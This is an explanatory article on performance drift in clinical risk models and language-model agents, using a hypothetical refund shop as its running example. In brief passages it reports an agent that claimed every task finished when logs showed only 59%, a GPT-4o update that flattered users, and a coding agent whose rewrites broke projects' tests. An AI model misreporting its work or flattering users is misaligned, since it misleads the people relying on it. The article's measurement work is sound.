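Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with their record software and alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, after nurses there reported too many of them.

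Part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert came from a fall in the number of patients, not from a failure of the model. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Had alerts stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in alerts, to 1,363 a day.

Those additional alerts may have been right, because many of the new patients were severely ill. More than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Wong and colleagues found a heavier burden on staff, but they did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures don't show whether its predictions got worse. They add that even accurate alerts might have had limited use, because hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

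### When a warning prevents the event

Hospitals use risk models so that staff can act on the predictions, but when staff succeed in preventing an event, the model looks less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model is fitted to data from patients who were treated without its help. Once its warnings lead to effective treatment, some of the predicted events no longer happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

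In the invented example of 1,000 patients, staff now treat all 200 high-risk patients, and the treatment prevents two thirds of their deaths, so 20 die instead of 60. Among the other 800, 40 die as before. Observed deaths are now 60% of the predicted number, and the c-statistic has dropped from 0.72 to 0.57. By both measures the model has badly deteriorated, although it has helped to save 40 lives.

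A hospital that trusted these figures and refitted the model to the new data could harm patients. The high-risk group's predicted risk would fall to 10%, below the 20% threshold for treatment, so staff would stop treating those patients and their death rate would rise again.

It is less clear how often this happens. Reynard and colleagues expect it to affect T-MACS, but their paper is a study plan and does not measure the effect. To measure it, a hospital would need to compare similar patients whose staff did and did not see the warning. Hiding warnings at random would give the best comparison, but is hard to defend if the warnings save lives. Running the model before launch without showing staff its warnings is easier and shows how well it ranks untreated patients, though that baseline will gradually become outdated.

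### Models that were inaccurate from the start

A model can perform poorly at a hospital without having declined there. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the original Epic Sepsis Model was a regression with static coefficients. Independent evaluations found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Without an earlier measurement of the same model at the same hospital, a poor result does not show that performance declined, even for a model with fixed coefficients.

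The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that the sepsis model had a weakness from the start. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% when it used data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used data from before they ordered a blood culture. It had apparently learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such a model does well in tests on past records but adds little on the ward, and this can remain true for years without any drift.

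Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports c-statistics from 0.82 to 0.92, along with many false alarms. This 0.10 spread between sites is larger than most reported changes over time. So comparing one hospital's results at launch with another's current results can't show whether a model has drifted.

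*Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) applied EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE, to 103,404 Dutch operations between 2013 and 2019. The model overestimated deaths throughout. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths varied between 0.50 and 0.95 from quarter to quarter, partly by chance, since an average quarter had only 103 deaths. The patients changed a great deal over the period. Planned operations, for example, fell from 75% of the total to 54%. Yet the study found no substantial change in the model's performance. A hospital that monitored only the inputs would have raised a false alarm, because a large shift in inputs does not prove that a model has become less accurate.

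### How common the decline is

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* states that most clinical AI models lose much of their effectiveness within years of deployment. The main counterexample is a study by Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, who trained models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. The c-statistics did not change significantly between years for any condition at either hospital. The average gap between predicted and observed risk did not clearly grow either, although the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium shifted at one of the hospitals. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic.

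At the hospital where the curves shifted, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%, so nearly all of the additional alerts must have been false. The researchers think the rise was probably caused by longer patient records, which contained more observations. A separate analysis, which weighed the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones, found no significant loss of usefulness, but staff might still find the model less useful when they receive 45% more alerts for the same number of cases.

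The test was also fairly easy. The researchers made each prediction at the end of the hospital stay, when the most information was available, and left out earlier years in which staff had probably missed cases of delirium. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, which sells hospital software.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports the opposite result for four systems observed in routine use for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time. The table includes the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme, for example when a model predicts a risk of nearly 100% for a group of patients but only 75% of them have the event.

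| System | c-statistic before launch | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward | Slope before launch | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: complications, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

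In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened while the ranking was still almost as accurate as before. System D fits this pattern less well because its ranking was already getting worse in the first six months.

Kopanitsa also found that, in every system, the calibration slope was at least three times as strongly associated with missing inputs as with patient demographics. In systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. A causal link is plausible, since a model can't use a blood test result that arrives after the prediction. But the evidence is only a correlation between things that changed over the same months, in one organization whose systems Kopanitsa does not name.

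Feedback may also have contributed. Systems A and B, which had the steepest falls in slope, showed their scores to ward and emergency staff. If staff prevented events among the patients with the highest scores, the slope would flatten. Kopanitsa discusses this bias but doesn't estimate its size. Feedback probably isn't the whole explanation, because the share of patients with the event barely changed (between 8.7% and 9.1% for system A).

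These studies suggest that a fixed model often keeps ranking patients by risk accurately for years if the format of their records stays the same. The risks it predicts become inaccurate more easily, and a particular hospital cannot assume that either the ranking or the predicted risks will stay accurate.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

Most of these changes can also happen at the refund shop. New customers change the mix of requests, a shorter refund window changes the right answers, and a courier can rename a field as abruptly as the Boston hospital replaced its codes. Feedback can also occur. If the agent flags suspicious refund claims and staff then deter the fraudsters, its later flags will look like false alarms. The Epic and EuroSCORE II results also give the shop a reason to test the agent on the shop's own requests at launch, because without a score from March, the shop can't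 tell whether a poor score in June reflects a decline.

Calibration is harder to apply to an agent, because an agent rarely gives a single risk estimate. It looks up an order, reads a policy, writes to a customer and issues a refund, and none of these steps comes with a probability to compare with an outcome. The shop could ask the agent how confident it is in each decision and compare its answers with the outcomes, as a hospital would. The agent might still rank its doubtful cases correctly after its stated confidence has become too high.

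A bigger difficulty is that many of an agent's outcomes are never recorded, because nobody grades its work. A hospital records a patient's death whether or not anyone is checking a model, but the shop may not notice a wrong refund unless the customer complains. Hospital outcomes can also be delayed, and in Kopanitsa's systems they took between a day and eight weeks to arrive. The shop can still count failed tool calls and empty fields immediately, as a hospital can count missing inputs, but these counts don't show whether the agent's decisions were right.

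EuroSCORE II is a published list of coefficients, so van Dijk and colleagues could apply exactly the same model to patients from 2013 and 2019 and look for causes outside it. If a shop rents its model, the provider may have changed it in the meantime, so the shop can't rule out the model itself as a cause.

A risk model scores each patient separately. It has no long context in which an instruction could come to have less effect, no earlier mistakes of its own to copy, and no notes from past sessions, so the history of hospital risk models contains no evidence about those causes of drift in language model agents.

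Some changes may do less harm to an agent than to the Boston models, which could not identify 220045 as the new code for heart rate. If a field called "delivery_date" appears where "arrival_date" used to be, a language model can often infer that the two mean the same thing. The inference can also be wrong, and the model's reply will then look as normal as a correct one.

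## Changes in an agent's tools, data and users

A language model may guess correctly that "delivery_date" has replaced "arrival_date", but it can't get a delivery date from a tracking service that the courier has shut down. Much of the early evidence about changing tools involves tools that became unavailable, and comes from researchers whose benchmarks stopped working.

### Services that close and web tasks that expire

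ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, has agents answer requests by calling many real online services. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the researchers called those services again, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the rest were unavailable, and some now required authorization. The researchers also reran four of the original methods with the same date-stamped version of ChatGPT and the same open model, and all four scored lower than their published results. To check that unavailable services could cause such a drop, they set up to half of the working tools to return an error message. Scores fell substantially as the share of broken tools rose.

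Changes to websites cause the same problem. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, another benchmark from 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Some of these tasks were still possible, since an agent may find a new route when the recorded clicks no longer work, but a grader that expects the old route would fail it. Even a maintained benchmark needs regular repairs. *WebCanvas* (2024) reports that 18 of its tasks needed fixing within three months.

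A task's reference answer can become outdated even if the website still works. In 13 of 100 public tasks that *WebFovea* (2026) examined, the reference answer no longer matched the live site or relied on a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. An agent that reads such a page correctly gets a lower score than it deserves.

### Redesigned pages and added tools

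For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with designs from the early web to today's. They kept the tasks and data the same, so any difference in success had to come from the version of the site. One small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed 2.6% of tasks on the oldest version, 21.4% on the fourth and 14.2% on the fifth when it worked from screenshots with the clickable elements marked. When it read the page's text or code instead, its success rates on its best and worst versions differed by only seven or eight percentage points. This is probably because redesigns change a page's look more than its underlying text. The model was weak on every version, so these figures are a poor guide to how much performance a strong agent would lose.

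Training a model on one version of a site made it worse on a later version. Another small model, Qwen-3 4B, scored 22.0% on the oldest version and 18.8% on the fifth before this training. After training on the oldest version, it scored 23.0% there but only 9.7% on the fifth. If a company fine-tunes a model on its current website and then freezes the weights, the model's performance may therefore drop more after the next redesign than a general model's would.

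Agents that call tools directly don't see a page, but they do read each tool's name, description and list of fields. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, changed this text without changing what the tools do. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks:

| Change to the interface | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
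| Renamed fields | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The scores in the "before" column differ by up to a point even though the interface was the same each time, so the first two effects are too small to distinguish from noise. The added tool did more harm, but each of these tasks originally offered the model only one tool, so the addition gave it a choice for the first time. An agent that already chooses among 30 tools might react differently to a 31st. On another benchmark with harsher changes, GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points.

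Real tools change often. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists 18 patterns of change in MCP servers, from an edited description to a removed tool. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), 40.6% of the servers with more than one registered version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. The registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so developers can't use it to tell when a description has changed.

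A tool update can widen what an agent can do without breaking any of its old calls. *SchemaCaps* (2026) looked at 580 changes that left every old call valid and found that 14.5% of them did this. For example, the shop's payment provider might add an optional "amount" field to its refund tool, which would let the agent refund more than the customer paid. The changes of this kind came from just six servers, so the percentage may not hold for tools in general.

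### Scheduled checks and replays

Each night, the shop can call every tool with the same request about a test order and compare the field names, data types and values in the reply with a saved copy. It should also save the list of tools and their descriptions, because an added tool changes what the agent reads without changing any existing tool's reply.

Checking the format of an agent's calls can catch many of the failures that follow an interface change. Across two benchmarks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted 67 tasks that Qwen3.5-9B got right before the interface changed and wrong afterwards. In 65 of them, the model had made an invalid or incomplete call, which simple software can detect. Telling the model what was wrong with its call and letting it correct the mistake raised accuracy on the 300 tasks from 71.7% to 81.3%. In a separate run, repeating the request without this feedback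 gave 72.7%.

A format check can't detect a wrong value in the right format. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied documented changes to Python, Node.js and the database SQLite, many of which raise no error. In one case, a function for adding numbers became more accurate, so its results no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger. Checks on typical inputs passed 41.0% of faulty repairs to programs affected by such changes, and adding a single unusual input based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote whole programs, the extra input helped less, cutting the share of faulty programs that passed from 71.3% to 48.1%, though the model wrote few faulty programs. The study concerns repairs to code, but an agent's tools pose the same problem because ordinary requests may never trigger the behaviour that changed. If the courier announces a new way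 of reporting split deliveries, the shop's nightly check should include a split delivery.

Too many checks can overwhelm staff with alerts about harmless edits. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) therefore tests drift detectors both on changes that break an agent's procedures and on changes to text or values that don't break them. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes periodic manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks, which will be automated only once the automatic checks prove accurate.

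A nightly check can show that a tool has changed, but the shop needs a replay to find out whether the change hurts the agent. At launch, the shop records the tool descriptions and replies for a set of tasks. Later, it runs the agent on those tasks with the recorded tools and again with the live ones, in a test account so that no real refunds go out. If the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks with the recorded tools and 80% with the live ones, the live tools or their contents are responsible for the difference. If it succeeds on 80% with both, any drop since launch has another cause. Keeping the same test orders in the live system helps the shop tell a changed tool from changed records.

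During a replay, an agent may make a call that isn't in the recording. Guo and colleagues handled this in their benchmark by looking for a saved reply, then trying the real service, and finally having GPT-4 Turbo imitate the service from its documentation. The shop shouldn't use the real service in the recorded condition, because that would introduce the changes the shop wants to exclude. It can use imitated replies, but should report those runs separately in case the imitation is wrong.

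The other problem is dates. An order that arrived on 3 March qualifies for a refund in a March recording but not in June. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) solve this for booking tasks in *WebPageBench* by moving all the dates in a task forward by the same amount. Their mock websites can also swap a single control, such as a pop-up calendar for a typed date, without altering the task or the conditions for success. Comparing an agent's results before and after a swap would measure the effect of a redesign precisely, but they haven't published results for individual controls. They also found that an agent's own account of its success is unreliable. One agent declared every task finished, but according to the sites' logs it had finished only 59%.

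An agent with a memory store can also use a new tool the way it used the old one. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to test how agents adapt when their memories still describe the old interface. The shop can test this by repeating the live run with an empty store.

### Old rules in prompts and documents

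When a shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, its agent has to find the new rule and follow it instead of any old version it also reads.

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence, because many software projects keep a file of standing instructions for them. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) built 40 projects in which this file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project and followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed the old code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20, the project then failed its own tests.

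Following the file is sometimes correct, since a team may adopt a new convention before updating its code. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents could therefore follow the code and mainly lacked guidance on which source to trust. Wu attributes their preference for the file to training, in which models learn to give instructions more weight than text returned by a tool.

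If this is right, a refund agent with "30 days" in its system prompt may keep applying that rule even after it looks up a policy page that lists 14. The shop could add a sentence to the prompt giving the policy page precedence. The sentence should name that page specifically, because ranking other tool results below the system prompt protects the agent. If any retrieved text could override its instructions, a dishonest customer could easily manipulate it.

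An outdated instruction can cause harm that doesn't show up in the success rate. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) examined 732 runs on 22 maintenance tasks with three outdated instructions from real projects. When the file gave an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct one, an increase of a third. The other two instructions made no detectable difference. The agents generally recovered from the immediate failures, but none corrected the instruction file, so every later run would start with the same mistake.

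### Rules that change during a run

A rule can also change after the agent has read it. If the agent looks up the refund policy at step 3 and the shop changes it at step 40, the old text is still in the context at step 80. In October 2026, Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Mitigating Autonomous Agent Policy Inertia Through Centralized Rule-Drift Verification* reported that agents whose rules changed mid-task repeated outdated decisions in over a third of test cases.

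That figure probably comes from a study in the briefing's list of references, which measured something different. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eight models make series of decisions in invented scenarios in fields such as finance and healthcare. Each case consists of several values, and a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best. The agent can investigate the rule by making up cases and seeing how well each action would do. Partway through, without telling the agent, the researchers replace one of the values the rule depends on and reverse the effect of another.

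Six of the models had learned to do clearly better than chance before the change. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, they lost an average of 26.9 points immediately afterwards. By the end, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Copying earlier decisions is unlikely to explain these losses, because the researchers had deleted the agent's past cases and decisions from the context. But the context still included the results of the agent's own investigations, and those from before the change were now misleading.

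The briefing's "over a third" most likely refers to the 36.3% of eligible episodes in which agents described the rule identically before and after the change. That figure measures what agents reported about the rule, not the decisions the briefing refers to. An agent can also give the same description twice without keeping an old belief. If it never detected that a value mattered, its description won't change when that value stops mattering. Wang and colleagues found that such incomplete descriptions were common. The share of identical descriptions varied widely between models and was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

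The shop's agent has an easier job because it can reread the refund policy instead of inferring it from results. The briefing suggests testing this by pausing a run after the agent has read the policy, changing the policy, and letting the run continue. If the agent applies the old policy, the shop can make it reread the policy before each refund. A safer fix is for ordinary software to check each refund against the current policy just before the money goes out, since this works regardless of what is in the agent's context.

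### Date-stamped questions and old indexes

To find outdated answers, the shop can write test questions that give the date of purchase and the date of the customer's message. Each question is paired with the correct answer and the policy that supports it. Suppose the 14-day window applies to purchases from 1 May. A customer who bought a lamp on 20 April and writes on 10 May still gets a refund, but one who bought it on 2 May and writes on 22 May doesn't, although both waited 20 days. An agent that always applies the newest document would wrongly refuse the first customer. *BizAgentBench* (2026) includes this kind of problem and gives the example of an expired insurance policy that may still cover a past incident.

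The set should also include rules that the shop has added or withdrawn. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses a series of four simulated business systems, each differing from the last by one modified, added or removed rule. Changing one rule at a time shows which kind of change the agent misses. A withdrawn rule may be the hardest to notice, because the only sign is that something stops happening.

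If the agent searches an index of documents, the shop can run the same questions on the same day with the current index and with a copy from March. It should look separately at questions whose answers have changed since March and questions whose answers haven't:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Changed answers are right only with the current index | The agent is using the updated documents |
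| Changed answers are wrong in the old way with both indexes | The search still finds the old document, or the old rule is in the prompt or memory |
| Unchanged answers are worse with the current index | New documents are crowding out the right ones, or the update damaged the index |

An agent's search results can help explain a wrong answer. *StaleBench* (2026) classifies the top result as the right fact with its current value, the right fact with an outdated value, or the wrong fact. Outdated values call for removing or labelling old documents, while wrong facts call for a better search. If the current value came first and the agent still gave the old answer, the fault is in how the agent uses its results. *StaleBench* also measures how often the results contain both a current and an outdated version. This number can be misleading by itself because it can also fall when the index loses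 the current version.

Test questions go out of date too. WebFovea proposes storing each reference answer with a time-stamped screenshot of the evidence. Adding recent cases keeps a test relevant, but the shop shouldn't also use those cases to improve the agent. *Trace2Policy* (2026) is a system that audits shipping records, and its developers edited its rules over 22 days. Its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.8% on cases from a recent week, but the developers had studied those cases when they wrote some of the new rules. On cases from before the editing began, accuracy rose only from 77.0% to 77.3%.

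### Users who bring harder tasks

Customers who find that an agent handles simple refunds well may start bringing it more complicated ones. The agent's overall success rate then falls even if it handles each kind of request as well as before, just as a hospital's death rate can rise when it admits sicker patients.

A formula that demographers have long used to compare rates can separate the two effects. Let w be the share of requests of type i, and s the agent's success rate on that type, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. Overall success S is the sum of w × s over all types, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

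S₁ − S₀ = Σᵢ (wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀) × (sᵢ₀ + sᵢ₁)/2 + Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ − sᵢ₀) × (wᵢ₀ + wᵢ₁)/2

The first sum is the task-mix part, which is zero if the shares stay the same. The second is the within-type part, which is zero if the agent does as well on every type as before. In this invented example, the shop sorts requests into easy and hard ones:

| | Success on easy | Success on hard | Easy/hard mix | Overall success | Task-mix part | Within-type part |
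|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 90% | 50% | 80/20 | 82% | | |
| Later, agent unchanged | 90% | 50% | 50/50 | 70% | −12 | 0 |
| Later, agent improved | 92% | 56% | 50/50 | 74% | −11.4 | +3.4 |

At launch, overall success is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. When the two types have equal shares, it is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%, a fall of 12 points even though the agent has not changed. In the last row, the agent has improved on both types, but its overall score is still 8 points lower than at launch.

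Benchmark scores show how large the effect can be. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that one web agent completed 60.3% of the 643 tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark. After the researchers removed 107 tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from their network, the same agent's score was 69.2%, because the grader had accepted only 17 of its answers to the removed tasks. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), another team excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult, and a third made tasks easier, for example by accepting a recipe with 4.5 stars where the original required five. Comparing scores from these teams could suggest progress or decline where there was none.

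The formula's accuracy depends on how well the shop sorts its requests. Suppose "easy" requests include plain ones, on which the agent succeeds 95% of the time, and tangled ones, on which it succeeds 70%. At launch, 80% of easy requests are plain, so the agent succeeds on 90% of easy requests overall. If the plain share falls to 40%, success drops to 80%. Because the shop's records don't distinguish plain from tangled requests, the drop appears in the formula as a within-type change, which wrongly suggests that the agent has become worse.

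If nobody asked about tax invoices in March, there is no earlier success rate to use as s₀ in the formula. The shop should report such new kinds of request separately and calculate the two parts for the rest. Success rates for rare types are also imprecise. For example, a rate of 50% based on 20 requests has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

The shop also has to sort requests by what the customer asked, not by how the run went. If it labels a request hard because the agent took many steps or handed it to a person, more requests will be labeled hard when the agent gets worse, and the formula will wrongly attribute the decline to a change in what customers ask.

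Customers may also start writing differently, for instance by sending shorter messages or raising several problems at once. There seems to be little published evidence on how such changes affect deployed agents. The shop can test for them by running March and June requests of the same type on the same day, with recorded tool results. If the agent still succeeds on 90% of the March requests but only 80% of the June ones, the requests have become harder in a way the shop's categories miss. If it succeeds on 80% of both, the agent or something in its setup has changed.

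### Graders who change their standards

A score can also fall because graders have become stricter. *Who Validates the Validators?*, which introduced the term "criteria drift", found that some of the criteria people used depended on the outputs they had seen. After reading hundreds of polite but vague replies, the shop's graders may start failing replies that they passed in March.

Automatic graders can also distort scores, as Guo and colleagues found with ToolBench. Its grader, GPT-3.5, first classified each task as solvable or unsolvable, and agents automatically passed any task classified as unsolvable. The researchers tested two methods on the same 200 tasks, three times each. The grader classified 151 to 168 tasks as solvable when grading the first method, but only 116 to 132 when grading the second. The first method's pass rate was 31.5% to 37.5%, and the second's was 46.5% to 55.0%.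 Both had solved about the same number of tasks, so nearly all of the second method's apparent advantage came from the grader.

The shop can measure a change in standards by having its current graders regrade old transcripts. It mixes transcripts from March and June, removes the dates and the original grades, and shuffles them. The change in the reported score then splits into two parts:

June score − March score = (June transcripts, graded now − March transcripts, graded now) + (March transcripts, graded now − March transcripts, graded in March)

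Suppose graders in March passed 90% of that month's transcripts. Today's graders pass 84% of the same transcripts and 80% of those from June. Of the ten-point fall, six points come from stricter grading and four from everything else. With 100 transcripts from each month, the four-point difference could easily be chance. The six-point difference is usually more reliable because it compares two gradings of the same transcripts. The shop should also have today's graders grade some transcripts twice to see how often they disagree with themselves.

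Graders who regrade old transcripts need the rules that applied on each transcript's date, or they will mistake a new policy for a new grading standard. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a case of suspected referral abuse in which "no violation" has four points and "misleading ad copy" has three. Under the original rule, the finding with the most points wins, so the right decision is to take no action. An amended rule gives priority to violations that require closing the account, so the right decision on the same facts is to close it. A grader who applied the amended rule to an old transcript would fail an agent that had correctly followed the original one.

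Blinding is rarely perfect, because a product name or an old price can reveal a reply's date. Regrading can't correct customers' own ratings. If customers rate the agent lower in June, but the shop's graders find its June replies as good as those from March, customers may have come to expect more.

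## What providers change behind the same model name

The refund shop may find that its tools, records, customers and graders have not changed, yet its agent is doing worse. If it rents its model, it should then check whether the provider has changed something. The shop has called the same model name since March, but that name identifies only part of the system that produces the replies.

### What a name leaves open

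| What can change | Effect on the agent | Can the shop hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Version behind an alias | A short name starts pointing to a newer model | Yes, by calling a specific version |
| Numerical precision | Storing numbers with fewer digits shifts the token scores | Only on its own machines |
| Hardware and compilers | The same weights run through different arithmetic, or through a bug | Only on its own machines |
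| Routing | Some requests go to servers with a different setup | Only on its own machines |
| Safeguards | A filter blocks a request or hands it to a weaker model | Only on its own machines |
| System prompt | The vendor of a ready-made agent adds an instruction | Yes, in its own harness |
| Default reasoning effort | The model reasons less before it answers | Yes, by setting the level in every request |
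| Trimming of context | The agent loses text it still needed | Yes, in its own harness |

A shop that buys a finished agent may still control some of the items in the last three rows. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes settings in Claude Code for the model name, the effort level and the automatic shortening of long conversations. These settings help only customers who know that a default has changed.

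### Pinned versions and retired ones

Pinning means calling a specific model version instead of an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. A company that used an alias could therefore get new weights without changing its code.

The name of an alias can look just like the name of a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated version of that model. But claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with that generation.

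Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of a fixed version but, as Huang noted, the promise doesn't cover the systems that serve it. Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behaviour under an unchanged model name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. That may be right for someone who sends single prompts, but an agent's tools, memory and users can also change.

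Pinned versions also expire. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the automation company Make warned its customers that workflows using either model would stop working. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* recommends replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6.

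A company that hosts other companies' models can extend such a deadline, but the pinned model name then returns a different model's answers. Databricks normally gives its customers 30 days' notice. If a model's maker announces a retirement only two weeks ahead, Databricks redirects requests to a similar version for another two weeks, according to its *Retired models policy*. The replacement has the same price and is usually a nearby version, such as 3.1 for 3.0.

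A forced migration at least has a known date. During the notice period, the shop can run both versions on the same tasks on the same day. It should also save the old version's outputs then, because it will lose access to that version when the period ends.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The public argument over silent changes goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models. In the first release of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

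Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "composite", so a test of composite numbers could have suggested a huge improvement. The programs failed largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers ran the text with the marks still in it, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

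Chen, Zaharia and Zou later made half of the numbers composite, and accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on that set. So under this prompt, the March version was distinguishing primes from composites, but the June version hardly was. The objection explains much of the original result but not all of it.

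A change in output format can hurt an agent's performance as much as a loss of ability. If the shop's software executes the model's code directly, the formatting marks will stop the code from running. The agent will then succeed less often, though a single line of code that strips the marks would fix the problem.

OpenAI itself agreed that an update in April 2025 had made GPT-4o worse. It released the updated model in ChatGPT on April 25 under the existing name, and began to roll it back three days later after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that its automatic evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

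### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Quality can also fall with the weights untouched. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* gives the details:

- A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context length. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of that model's requests.
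- A faulty configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted the output. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A compiler bug, also on TPUs, disturbed the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens before the software draws one. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The 16% is a peak, and the misrouted requests were not spread evenly across users. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, points out that routing was "sticky", so a session that had gone to the wrong servers kept going there. If each request had a separate 16% chance of being misrouted, more than 80% of agent runs with ten requests would include at least one misrouted request. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of runs would be misrouted from start to finish and the rest would be unaffected. Kellogg also guesses that the long-context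 servers ran a somewhat differently trained model, which would mean that one name covered two sets of weights.

Anthropic said its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the final scores barely moved (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong unless users sent them in as feedback. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

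At the time, Anthropic's *All models* said that versions with the same date were identical on every platform, so developers could "rely on stable performance". Performance was not stable, even though the weights may have been identical throughout.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began to investigate complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API, through which developers call the model directly. Developers who had built an agent on the SDK might therefore have noticed a difference, while those who called the API from their own software would not have.

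On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. Anthropic changed the default back to high on April 7.

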